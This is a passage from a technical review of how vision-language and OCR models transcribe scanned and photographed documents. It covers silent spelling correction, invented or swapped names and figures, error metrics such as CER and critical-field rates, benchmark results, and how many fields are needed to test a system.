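The 88% needed both the image and the prior, because the prior could not reproduce an unfamiliar page without the image. Liang and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that most of the accuracy at high compression comes from the prior rather than from visual recognition. Their experiment does show that at 64 tokens the image alone was far from enough, and that a good score on ordinary prose is weak evidence of how well the same model would read a list of part numbers.

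The 20% figure comes from one model at the setting with the fewest vision tokens, and four times as many tokens tripled it, so it should not be applied to multimodal models in general. Random mixed-case strings are also harder to read than almost anything in a real document. A *c* and a *C* differ only in size, and random strings probably break into more text tokens than real words do, so the model had to write more text tokens from the same number of vision tokens.

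The other nine systems that Liang and colleagues class as writing text directly from the image all lost accuracy on random letters, by 17 to 60 points. MonkeyOCR lost the least, perhaps because it works in stages; Wei and colleagues list it as a pipeline. PaddleOCR-v5 lost only 5 points, so the letters in the image files were legible. Another pipeline, MinerU, failed on both kinds of text because its layout step treated each page as a single box. The comparison did not include Claude, Gemini or GPT.

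### Planted errors in sharp print

A model that gets only 64 tokens has to guess, but a model may also change text that it could have read. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, an Amazon study, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 1,455 single-page documents: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean.

They started from ordinary web text and altered about 5% of the characters in three ways. Scrambling turned "standard" into "sdanartd", random substitution turned it into "xkpmewqi", and look-alike substitution turned it into "stsndord". They then rendered each altered text as a sharp page in 9-point type. The altered text served as the answer key, so restoring the correct spelling counted as an error. The prompt for the general models asked for all the text in the image and did not mention mistakes.

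The table gives the results for scrambled English words. The last column is the product of the previous two and estimates how many scrambled words each system silently corrected.

| System | Type | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Scrambled words silently corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | general | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |
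| olmOCR-2-7B | specialised | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| Gemma4-E2B | general | 5.5% | 35% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% |
| Gemma4-E4B | general | 3.9% | 30% | 1.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | specialised | 2.0% | 54% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | general | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | general | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | specialised | 6.0% | 14% | 0.8% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | specialised | 4.0% | 8% | 0.3% |
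| MinerU2.5-Pro | specialised | 1.2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | general | 3.5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| docTR | pipeline | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | pipeline | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

Even the worst system corrected fewer than one scrambled word in twenty, and Gemini-3-Flash corrected none. Silent correction is therefore common among multimodal models but avoidable. The alterations also affected how models read the surrounding words. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.4% of words wrong on clean pages, but 2.9% of the unaltered words on pages with scrambled ones. In Chinese and Korean the contrast between types was less clear, partly because Tesseract got 40% of Korean words wrong even on clean pages.

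Bigger models do not seem to solve the problem. Within two Qwen families, altered text added the fewest errors in the models with 2 billion parameters and more in all the larger ones, up to 30 billion. An earlier version of *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, by Lee, Mohta and colleagues, used other documents and also tested a Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters. That model made fewer errors than the 4-billion version, but when it misread look-alike substitutions in scientific papers, a larger share of its errors (80% against 64%) restored the original word and so left no visible sign of a misreading.

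To see where the corrections come from, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each of the 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of scrambled cases and 6.0% of look-alike cases, but never for random letters, which have no nearby word to restore. All the scrambled words it corrected had four to seven letters. The researchers also compared the model's internal representation of each scrambled word with its representation of the correct spelling. Of the 20 corrected words, 19 were in the quarter with the most similar representations.

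The model gave the altered words more attention than the correct ones, so inattention does not explain these cases. Liu, Shu and colleagues had found that layers that attend more to the text in a photograph are less biased towards the wrong word. The two findings are compatible, because the first compares words and the second compares layers, but neither supports the idea that more attention to the text would stop a model from correcting it.

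### One clean report and nine tools

The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a test on a real document rather than an artificial page of scrambled words. The consortium, which works on accessible publishing, ran a 317-page report through nine tools, about thirty times in all. The report has about 70,000 words of comparable prose, so the runs total about two million words. It comes from the public inquiry into the 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia and is a clean digital file.

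At first, Gemini Flash 3.5 seemed to get 3.34% of the words wrong. Most of these differences were errors in the PDF's embedded text, such as "COvID", where Gemini had read the page image correctly. The testers checked the rest by eye and found four real changes. Gemini had corrected "theme" to "them" and "came" to "come", altered the spelling of a Mi'kmaq place name, and changed the surname Mae to Mac.

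Other tools made more serious changes. Mistral OCR turned Portapique, the community where the shootings began, into "Portuguese" several times in each of five runs. Marker changed "denturist" to "dentist" and "Michaella" to "Michaela" in all seven of its runs, so rerunning it would not have exposed the errors. Equalify Reflow, in which Claude edits a first-pass transcription, made different changes each time, including "Highway 2" for "Highway 4" in one run. ABBYY FineReader 14, a traditional engine, kept every typo and name as printed. Its only errors were seven lost or misread accents and foreign letters, and all but one disappeared when the testers added French to its language settings.

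Four changes in 70,000 words is an excellent result by ordinary standards, and no reader would notice most of them. But the count leaves out tables and short paragraphs, which contain many critical fields. Gemini Flash 3.5 corrected "theme", although its predecessor, Gemini-3-Flash, left every scrambled word unchanged in the Amazon test. A likely reason is that "sdanartd" is plainly not a word, whereas "theme" is one letter away from the word that fits the sentence.

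Telling the model not to correct anything helps only partly. With a strict instruction to copy character for character, Gemini made zero to two changes in each of five runs and left "Mae" unchanged. The changes were small corrections to grammar and Mi'kmaq spellings, and they varied from run to run. In the Amazon study, a similar instruction roughly halved the extra errors that scrambling caused in Qwen3-VL-4B, from 2.0 to 1.1 percentage points, but the error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

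### When the prior helps and when it harms

On damaged prose, the prior helps far more than it hurts. The DeepSeek-OCR results can also be read as support for this. With 64 vision tokens, the model got about 20% of random text right but 88% of ordinary text, and much of that difference consists of words it recovered correctly. A person does the same when reading "th_ committee" as "the committee". This is one reason multimodal models beat Tesseract so clearly on pages like those in the Uruguayan archive.

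Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tested five open multimodal models on scans of old Arabic books. The models' median character error rates ranged from 10.5% to 20.8%, against 24.6% for Tesseract. However, Kraken, a conventional recogniser trained on similar books, reached 3.1%. Tesseract was trained mainly on modern or computer-generated print, so part of its deficit comes from unfamiliar type rather than from a weaker language prior.

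The same study suggests that the models rely mostly on expectations about how words are spelled, and much less on the sense of the sentence. Shuffling the order of words in clean Greek and Arabic text raised the models' median CER by less than 2 points. Altering the letters within words raised it by 11 to 42 points, compared with 3 to 6 for the conventional recognisers. Some of the larger increase may reflect difficulty with strange letter sequences rather than attempts to repair them.

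A fluent error doesn't prove that the model ignored the page either. Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much the image raised the probability of each token a model wrote. In olmOCR-2-7B, wrong whole words in Greek depended less on the image than confusions between similar letters did. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the wrong words depended on the image more than the letter confusions did, so something in the image had prompted them.

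The prior becomes harmful when the correct text is unusual. Zhang (2026), in *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?*, showed this with nine small recognisers that read single words cropped from photographs. Their accuracy was 10 to 18 points lower on rare words with rare letter combinations than on words of medium frequency. Rare combinations had little effect on their own. For one recogniser, they lowered accuracy by 0.1 points in common words and 7.6 points in rare ones. The part that writes out the letters was also more confident when wrong about these rare words than when wrong about ordinary ones, so even its internal probability was a poor warning of error.

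Names are the most common case, and models also replaced some names with others in the Uruguayan archive. Codes and numbers are different because the prior doesn't strongly favor any one reading. The model may still misread them, as OpenAI's browser agent Operator did with random strings on screen, but it then produces another plausible code instead of a familiar word.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 150 real product documents containing ten-character Amazon product codes. Small multimodal models that extracted the codes directly from the page scored from 35% to 94% on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong codes. When a separate OCR system transcribed the page first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then picked out the codes, most scores were above 90%, and the best was 99%. The comparison favors the two-step method, since Claude is much better than a small model at finding the right strings.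 Still, the wide range of scores among the small models is a good reason to test a model on codes before using it to extract them.

The prior can favor the wrong language. Gardella and colleagues found that Surya, another OCR model, often read unclear Spanish words as English ones. The effect is stronger for scripts that are rare in training data. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) reports that models produced text in the wrong script in 68.4% of cases on average and returned nothing in only 6.0%.

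How much harm a model does by correcting misspellings in the original depends on what the transcript is for. In the Uruguayan documents, Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" as it was. The correction may help someone searching the archive, but a historian or a court that needs the exact wording cannot tell from the transcript which spellings are the typist's and which are the model's.

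## Measuring errors so that wrong names and numbers count

The usual OCR scores give every character or word equal weight. They can separate a poor system from a decent one, but they are much less useful for choosing between two good systems, because a plausible misreading of a name or an amount barely changes the score.

### Edit distance and the scores built on it

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Suppose a page reads "invoice 4817" and the transcript reads "invoce 4877". One letter is missing and one digit is wrong, so the distance is 2.

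CER divides this distance by the $N$ characters of the correct text. With $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions and $I$ insertions,

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} = \frac{1 + 1 + 0}{12} \approx 17\%.$$

The word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with whole words. Both words in the example are wrong, so the WER is 100%. Normalised similarity, where higher is better, is usually found by dividing the distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1. The example scores 83%.

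CER and WER can exceed 100%. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) gives an example with the texts "hello" and "hello world". If the page contains only "hello" and the model outputs "hello world", it has added six characters, including the space, to a text of five, so the CER is 120%. A model that gets stuck repeating itself can therefore score far worse than one that returns nothing.

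Reading order also affects these scores. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two faulty transcripts of a page with a sidebar. Normalised similarity was 63.8 out of 100 when the sidebar was in the wrong place and 81.9 when it was missing. The misplaced sidebar scored lower because a moved block counts twice, as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another, even though the reader still has every word.

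There are two ways to average error rates over many pages. A macro average takes the mean of the pages' error rates, so a short memo counts as much as a dense report. A micro average divides the total number of errors by the total number of characters, which gives longer pages more weight. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends reporting both.

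### One wrong digit in 2,000 characters

CER can be lower for the less useful of two transcripts, because it counts every character error equally. Suppose a page has 2,000 characters and 20 critical fields. A transcript with a single wrong digit, in one of those fields, has a CER of 0.05%, but 5% of its critical values are wrong. A transcript with 20 single-character typos in ordinary words and every field right has a CER of 1%, twenty times as high, but it is more useful to someone who needs those values, for example to pay an invoice.

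*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives a real example in which the specialised model GLM-OCR read the total on a bill of lading, a shipping document, as USD 420,370.00 instead of USD 426,370.00. One wrong character made the total $6,000 too low.

Even a very accurate system gets some long fields wrong. If it reads each character correctly 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting a 16-character account number right is

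$$0.995^{16} \approx 0.92,$$

so about one account number in 13 is wrong. For a page with 20 fields of eight characters each, the chance that every field is right is $0.995^{160}$, or about 45%.

Real errors cluster on bad pages and in bad regions rather than occurring independently, so more fields are intact than the formula predicts. Only counting the intact fields gives the actual number.

### The Uruguayan archive

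The study of microfilmed pages by Gardella and colleagues, published in July 2026, shows how much the choice of score matters. The 175 pages it uses come from the Berrutti archive, which holds more than three million pages that government agencies produced, mostly during the dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Researchers use the archive to identify victims and reconstruct state violence, so a wrong name in a transcript can do serious harm.

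Because the archive is sensitive, the researchers tested only models they could run on their own computers, which excluded Claude, Gemini and GPT. They tested three general multimodal models, ten specialised ones and four conventional systems. They ran one of the general models, Qwen 3.6, both with and without its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem in writing before answering. The prompt told the models to put a marker where text was unreadable, to keep the original spelling, accents, punctuation, dates and numbers, and not to correct or expand anything or invent missing text.

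In October, Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026) went back to the same pages for *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* and marked 5,209 mentions of people, dates, places, organisations and identifiers. They then counted how many appeared in each transcript exactly as on the page. The table combines results from the two studies for some of the systems. The CER and WER means are macro averages.

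| System | Median CER | Mean CER | Mean WER | All mentions exact | People exact | Identifiers exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | 1.72% | 11.17% | 15.12% | 68.0% | 59.1% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 2.01% | 9.19% | 18.58% | 85.4% | 84.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 3.27% | 10.06% | 24.29% | 59.4% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| Surya | 4.00% | 8.87% | 19.13% | 67.2% | 53.3% | 68.1% |
| Chandra 2 | 4.38% | 13.19% | 22.86% | 73.1% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
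| GLM-OCR | 4.43% | 10.68% | 21.60% | 66.3% | 56.6% | 27.8% |
| DocTR (conventional) | 5.74% | 10.23% | 31.43% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 70.1% |
| PP-OCRv5 (conventional) | 8.18% | 10.87% | 27.33% | 48.3% | 33.2% | 63.1% |
| Tesseract (conventional) | 11.86% | 20.92% | 41.21% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 35.4% |

Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode has the lowest median CER, 1.72%, but a mean of 11.17%. The median doesn't reflect how bad the worst pages are, and a gap this wide means that most pages were nearly perfect and a few failed badly. If the good pages average 2%, about 16 blank transcripts out of 175 would raise the mean to 11%. Someone who tried the model on five pages could easily miss the bad ones.

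The older system DocTR has a lower mean CER than nine of the fourteen multimodal configurations, including Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, but a higher mean WER than twelve of them, apparently because its errors are small and spread over many words. Mariño and colleagues found that DocTR often got accented vowels and the letter *ñ* wrong, and each such mistake counts as one wrong character in CER but a whole wrong word in WER. When they accepted matches with up to two wrong characters, DocTR rose from thirteenth place to fourth for recovered mentions. DocTR is therefore a much better choice for a search engine that tolerates misspellings than its exact-match score suggests.

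Surya has the lowest mean CER, but it recovered only 67% of the mentions exactly, while Qwen 3.6 without reasoning recovered 85%. Mariño and colleagues also computed a CER for just the characters inside the marked mentions, and Surya's was again lower, at 9.9% against Qwen's 11.5%. If errors were independent, an 11.5% error rate per character would leave only about 30% of ten-character names intact. Qwen did far better than that, partly because its errors were concentrated in some places and partly because this CER also penalises text in the wrong order.

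With reasoning mode on, the model's share of mentions recovered was 17 points lower than with it off, even though its median was better. Neither study explains why. Failed pages probably account for much of the difference, because mentions are unevenly distributed. One page has 375 of the 5,209 mentions, so a model that fails on a few long lists of names misses a large share of the total.

### Four ways the transcripts failed

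Gardella and colleagues also read the transcripts and sorted the failures into four types.

The first is incomplete transcription, which includes skipped text and endless repetition. These failures are serious, but they raise the CER, so they show up in the usual scores.

Orthographic normalisation is the silent correction of the typist's spelling, punctuation or capitals, which costs only a character or two each time.

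Spurious additions are words that match nothing on the page, such as those the models wrote for a region with no readable text. The models also added names to lists of people, even where the print was clear. In an archive of political repression, such an error could put someone in a police file that never mentioned them.

Semantic substitutions, such as naming the wrong person or country, change the meaning of a sentence that still reads well. The replacement usually looked similar to the original, so the character error rate (CER) barely rose. Because most of the originals were clearly legible, checking only the faint pages would miss most of these errors.

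The study gives examples of these failures but does not count them, so it does not show how often a model adds or swaps a name. The October follow-up doesn't measure this either. It counts how many real mentions survive, so a transcript with ten invented names gets the same score as one with none. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) provides some evidence of the same pattern. It compared a Qwen model with TrOCR, a conventional neural recogniser, on historical print. Qwen made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them were real words, which a dictionary check cannot catch.

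### Benchmarks that score facts

Instead of computing edit distance, a benchmark can run a set of pass-or-fail tests on each page. *olmOCR 2* (2025) describes such tests, including ones that check whether a certain phrase appears exactly in the output. The resulting benchmark, olmOCR-bench, has 7,010 tests on 1,403 pages, including old scans, according to the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026). Unlike with edit distance, a sidebar in an unusual but acceptable place doesn't ruin the score. But every test has the same weight, so a missing phrase in a footnote can count as much as a wrong total.

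*FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests facts directly. Finance and accounting annotators marked 9,481 facts on 859 pages of public financial documents: numbers, dates, currencies and units, the companies and people concerned, and financial terms. A fact counts as correct only if the output has it in the right context with its sign, decimal point and scale intact. Accountants write negative numbers in brackets, so reading "(1,200)" as "1,200" is an error. GPT-4o judges the output, and an exact-match rule overrides it when it rejects a correct value.

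The table compares some of the thirteen systems. ROUGE-1 is a measure of how many words two texts share.

| System | ROUGE-1 | All facts | Numbers | Currencies and units | Companies and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 94.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.0% | 96.9% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.7% | 96.9% | 98.5% | 97.7% | 93.2% |
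| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.8% | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 94.2% |
| MinerU2.5 | 95.7% | 94.6% | 98.8% | 54.1% | 91.1% |
| PP-OCRv5 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.1% | 89.7% | 87.7% | 86.1% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 81.7% | 66.8% | 92.4% | 89.2% |

Qwen3.5-397B's output shares slightly more words with the correct text than Llama 4 Maverick's does, but it scores 7 points lower on getting the facts right. MinerU2.5 has the best score for numbers but loses almost half of the currencies and units, so its output may have the right figure without showing whether it is in dollars or millions of dollars.

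He et al. conclude that numbers and monetary units are the most fragile facts. That is true of the weaker systems, but the top four in the table do worst on companies and people, which fits the Uruguayan results better. GPT-5 may have scored low on numbers because it left out or rearranged a good deal of text, rather than because it misread a third of the digits. Its edit distance was about 16%, against less than 2% for Claude.

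A model can get most facts right and still make critical errors on many pages. Finance experts reviewed 306 page transcripts from six of these systems. Even Llama 4 Maverick, with 97% of facts correct overall, got at least one critical field wrong on 16% of its pages, and GPT-5 did so on 58%. All the models are at least a generation old, and the pages are clean digital documents, so the scores don't show how well models read scans.

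ParseBench-2, from November 2026, has newer models and a stricter way of scoring. Under its predecessor's table score, a table of 459 cells with ten wrong numbers still got 98.7 out of 100. Doulcet and colleagues therefore sorted errors into critical, major and minor ones. Critical errors include a wrong digit, a lost "not", a swapped day and month, and a value under the wrong column heading. For most kinds of content, the final score is

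$$\text{score} = \min(\text{content recovered},\ \text{severity cap}),$$

where each serious error lowers the cap. The design target is that one critical error should cost an otherwise perfect page at least ten points, however long the page is. On a short insurance notice, changing "30 days" to "60 days" brought the score down to 83.2. Marking a form value as illegible is only a major error, with a minimum cost of five points, so the benchmark penalises a guess that turns out wrong more than an honest gap.

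The best general model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 85.7 overall, with 94.1 on tables but 77.8 on forms. Gemini 4 scored 84.2. A product of LlamaIndex, the company that built the benchmark, came first with 90.1. The company also set the severity levels by its own judgement, and it tuned the scores on the same test cases it used to show that they work. But the benchmark reports individual errors, so users can apply their own penalties.

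A model's accuracy can differ widely between fields, even within one type of document. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4.1 extracted bank names from 750 cheque images almost without error, with an F1 score of 1.00, but scored 0.79 on dates. F1 penalises both missed and extra values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found nearly every date (304) but also returned 686 wrong ones. The main problem was choosing the right date rather than reading it. A score that ignored the wrong dates would have rated the model at 99%.

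*From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) found that invoice numbers caused the most errors for both Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro on receipts and invoices. The models, especially Gemini, sometimes changed an item's price or invented a tax line so that the items would add up to the total. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) reports that OCR damage to receipts often corrupted the date or amount in a field but left the field's type recognisable. A filled-in field is therefore weak evidence that its value is right.

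### Testing a system on one's own documents

None of these benchmarks can show how well a model will read a particular company's delivery notes or a particular archive's letters. A small test on the real documents is more useful and takes at most a few days of work for a single document type.

**Which fields are critical depends on the use.** As Lonkar points out, a date may matter little in a search index and a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. The list of critical fields should be final before anyone sees the results, along with the highest error rate the organisation will accept for each.

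The test sample should include pages drawn at random from each quality group, such as clean scans, faint or skewed scans, phone photographs and faxes. A random sample of the whole collection would include too few bad pages to support conclusions about them. Clean scans still need checking because the Uruguayan models swapped names in legible print.

Annotators should write the answer key from the images rather than start from a model's transcript, because they may accept the model's plausible errors. The key should hold the text exactly as printed and, in a separate column, the standard form of the value, such as 1250.00 for "1.250,00". Annotators should mark values that nobody can read as illegible rather than guess. A second person should independently read at least the critical fields. Where the two readings differ, the value may be ambiguous.

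**Score exact matches.** A field is either right or wrong. Differences that don't change the value, such as a missing thousands separator, can be forgiven if the rules say so in advance, but a letter O in place of a zero in an account number cannot. The critical-field error rate is

$$\frac{\text{critical fields that are wrong, missing or attached to the wrong item}}{\text{all critical fields in the sample}}.$$

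Invented values need a separate count because they have no entry in the answer key. It also helps to separate fields the model marked as unreadable from misreadings it didn't flag, since a person can deal with the marked fields. Comparing strings directly is safer here than asking another model to judge. When Doulcet and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 compare pairs of faulty transcripts, it preferred the one with the more severe error 29% of the time.

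An evaluation should report the error rate for the worst group of documents, because the average can hide it. Suppose a test covers 900 fields from clean scans, with 3 errors, and 100 fields from phone photographs, with 9. The overall error rate is 1.2%, but the rate for photographs is 9%. The average is irrelevant to a customer who sends only photographs. Types of field should also be reported separately, because a model that reads dates perfectly but account numbers poorly can still have a low average error rate.

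### How many fields to check

A test with no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent fields is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes the chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. If a model reads 300 fields without an error, the limit is 0.99%, so its true error rate could still be about one field in a hundred. A single error raises the limit to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a test needs 2,995 fields without an error.

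Each group needs its own sample, because 300 clean scans can't establish the error rate on photographs. Testing more groups also makes it more likely that at least one will look good by luck. A simple way to be 95% confident about five groups at once is to require 99% confidence for each. Showing that a group's error rate is below 1% then takes 459 error-free fields instead of 299.

These figures assume that the fields are independent, but fields on the same page share the same blur, the same typeface and often the same supplier's template. Suppose the 300 fields come from 15 pages with 20 fields each. If all the fields on a page were right or wrong together, the test would really have 15 observations, and the limit would be 18% rather than 1%. The true limit is usually somewhere in between. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between fields on a page, a standard correction divides the sample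 by $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, leaving the equivalent of about 103 fields and a limit near 3%. It is therefore better to check two or three fields from each of many pages, from as many different sources as possible, than to check the same number of fields from only a few pages.

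## Choosing a model for scanned and photographed pages

An organisation can only settle which model to use by testing on its own documents, but few have time to test sixty models. Published benchmarks can cut the list to three or four. Their results consistently show that small specialised models read flat scans of ordinary print very well and that older pipelines fail on tilted photographs. The best model for photographs differs between benchmarks, partly because they use different pages and partly because new versions come out every few months.

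### Three ways to make a hard test page

Most of these benchmarks measure document parsing, the conversion of a page image into structured text that preserves the page's tables, formulas and reading order. Many start from OmniDocBench, a collection of mostly born-digital pages with answer keys. The best models now score above 96 out of 100 on it, so researchers have looked for ways to make the pages harder.

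The easiest way to test models on degraded pages is to take clean pages and add blur, shadows, creases or compression with software. The answer key stays valid because the text doesn't change, and the researcher controls the strength of each effect, but the test is only as hard and as realistic as the simulation. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* introduced PureDocBench, in which each of 1,475 pages has a clean version, a version damaged by software and a version recaptured with a camera or as a compressed screenshot. Compared with the clean pages, the scores of 58 models fell by an average of 3.3 points out of 100 on the software-damaged pages and 11.6 on the recaptured ones.

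Recapturing a page means printing it and scanning or photographing the print, or photographing the page on a screen. The damage is real rather than simulated, and because the clean and damaged versions have the same content, any drop in the score comes from the capture. But a fresh print has no faded ink, worn type or stains, so a good score is only weak evidence that a model can read archival pages.

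Researchers can also collect documents that were already hard to read, such as real prescriptions and crumpled receipts. These are closest to everyday work, but annotators must work out the correct answers from the same poor images the model is given. Without a clean copy, researchers also can't tell how much of the error comes from the image and how much from difficult content. This limit also applies to WildDoc, a set of questions about documents photographed in real-world conditions.

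### Real5-OmniDocBench

The largest recapture test, *Real5-OmniDocBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), reproduces all 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench 1.5 under five conditions, for a total of 6,775 images.

They printed the pages at 1,200 dpi and scanned them for the first condition, leaving some prints crooked, stapled or bound and putting others through repeated rounds of printing and scanning. For the other four conditions they used phones from Apple, Xiaomi and OPPO:

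- Warping covers folded, rolled, crumpled and dog-eared sheets, and pages that curve into the spine of a book.
- Screen photography covers five kinds of display, from an office monitor to a phone.
- Illumination covers dim light, shadows, colour casts, glare from a flashlight, and pages seen through transparent material.
- Skew covers photographs taken at an angle, including some extreme ones.

The score combines text, tables and formulas. For text, it uses the text distance $d$, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. For tables, a measure called TEDS treats each table as a tree of rows and cells and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. For formulas, CDM renders both versions as images and matches the characters. Both run from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match. The overall score is

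$$\text{Overall} = \frac{100\,(1-d) + \text{TEDS} + \text{CDM}}{3}.$$

The paper defines "normalized edit distance" incorrectly. It gives the formula for normalised similarity, $1-d$, and then subtracts that from 1 again, so a perfect transcript would get no points for text. The published results add up only if the value subtracted from 1 is a distance. On scans, for example, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 has a text distance of 0.036, a table score of 94.12 and a formula score of 93.65, which gives 94.72. The paper prints 94.74 because of rounding.

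The table shows 11 of the 20 systems tested. The overall figure is the average of the five conditions.

| System | Type | Overall | Scan | Warping | Screen | Lighting | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | specialised | 93.19 | 94.74 | 92.48 | 92.78 | 93.28 | 92.66 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | specialised | 92.05 | 93.43 | 91.25 | 91.76 | 92.16 | 91.66 |
| GLM-OCR | specialised | 90.32 | 92.67 | 90.68 | 91.75 | 91.12 | 85.39 |
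| Gemini 3 Pro | general | 89.24 | 89.47 | 88.90 | 88.86 | 89.53 | 89.45 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | specialised | 88.96 | 92.11 | 88.72 | 91.29 | 91.31 | 81.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | general | 88.90 | 89.43 | 89.99 | 89.27 | 89.27 | 86.56 |
| PaddleOCR-VL (first version) | specialised | 85.54 | 92.11 | 85.97 | 82.54 | 89.61 | 77.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | general | 78.66 | 84.43 | 76.26 | 76.75 | 80.88 | 75.00 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | specialised | 73.01 | 89.59 | 66.53 | 71.65 | 76.02 | 61.28 |
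| PP-StructureV3 | pipeline | 64.45 | 84.68 | 59.34 | 66.89 | 73.38 | 37.98 |
| Marker 1.8.2 | pipeline | 60.10 | 70.27 | 58.98 | 63.65 | 66.31 | 41.27 |

PP-StructureV3 is usable on scans but close to useless on skewed photographs, where its text distance rises from 0.094 to 0.557. Its layout step relies on text blocks being upright. In a photograph taken at an angle, parallel lines converge, so the step cuts blocks in the wrong places and puts them in the wrong order.

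In tests by Cui and colleagues, only three of the twelve specialised models scored higher overall than Gemini 3 Pro. Their conclusion that compact specialised models consistently beat much larger general ones under physical stress therefore holds in their results only for the best few. DeepSeek-OCR 2 matched Gemini on scans but trailed it by 28 points on skew. Gemini's five scores are within 0.7 points of each other, so it is the safer choice for someone who can't control how people photograph pages.

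The overall score can also hide text errors, because formulas and tables make up two-thirds of it. MinerU2.5-Pro's overall score dropped 11 points from scanned to skewed pages, but its text distance rose fivefold, from 0.040 to 0.212. For documents without formulas, the text and table scores alone are a better guide.

There are two reasons to discount the results somewhat. First, the researchers belong to the Baidu team that develops PaddleOCR-VL, so the benchmark's distortions may resemble those in the model's training data. Second, they replaced the worst images. They ran several models on every photograph, had people inspect those on which all the models failed, and retook any that were illegible. They also turned sideways and upside-down images upright. A company whose customers send in photographs can't retake them all, so it should expect lower accuracy. The benchmark also can't show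 whether a model makes text up when it can't read the page, because it contains no illegible text.

### Specialised and general models on photographs

An earlier benchmark, *DocPTBench* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the Baidu results. It contains 1,381 photographed versions of 981 OmniDocBench pages. Of these, 981 are software simulations and 400 are real photographs of 100 pages under four conditions. Performance fell by an average of 25% for the specialised models and 18% for the general ones.

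These percentages are points of edit distance, averaged over text, formulas, tables and reading order, not relative declines, so the damage is worse than it sounds. The first PaddleOCR-VL's edit distance more than tripled, from 10.5 on clean English pages to 37.5 on photographs.

| System | Type | Clean | Photographed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general | 14.8 | 18.2 | 3.4 |
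| Qwen-VL-Max | general | 16.6 | 27.7 | 11.1 |
| olmOCR 2 | specialised | 16.1 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| dots.ocr | specialised | 12.5 | 33.7 | 21.2 |
| PaddleOCR-VL (first version) | specialised | 10.5 | 37.5 | 27.0 |
| Doubao 1.6 vision | general | 22.5 | 54.7 | 32.2 |
| Kimi-VL | general | 36.5 | 69.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | specialised | 13.4 | 54.4 | 41.0 |

The differences within each group are much larger than the seven-point gap between the two averages. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general models' average increase on English pages would be about 22 points instead of 18, so their apparent advantage on photographs is mostly due to that one model.

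Du and colleagues attribute the specialised models' losses to their layout steps. Many of these models first draw a box around each paragraph or table, then read the boxes one by one. An upright rectangle around a tilted or curved paragraph cuts off some words and includes others from the next block. This probably explains part of the loss, since flattening the photographs recovered much of it. But it can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek-OCR writes out the whole page without a separate layout stage and lost the most.

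The two benchmarks also cover different versions of PaddleOCR-VL. *DocPTBench* includes only the first, which also did badly on skewed photographs in the Baidu test. The versions that lead the Baidu ranking came out later.

### Does training on distorted pages explain the improvement?

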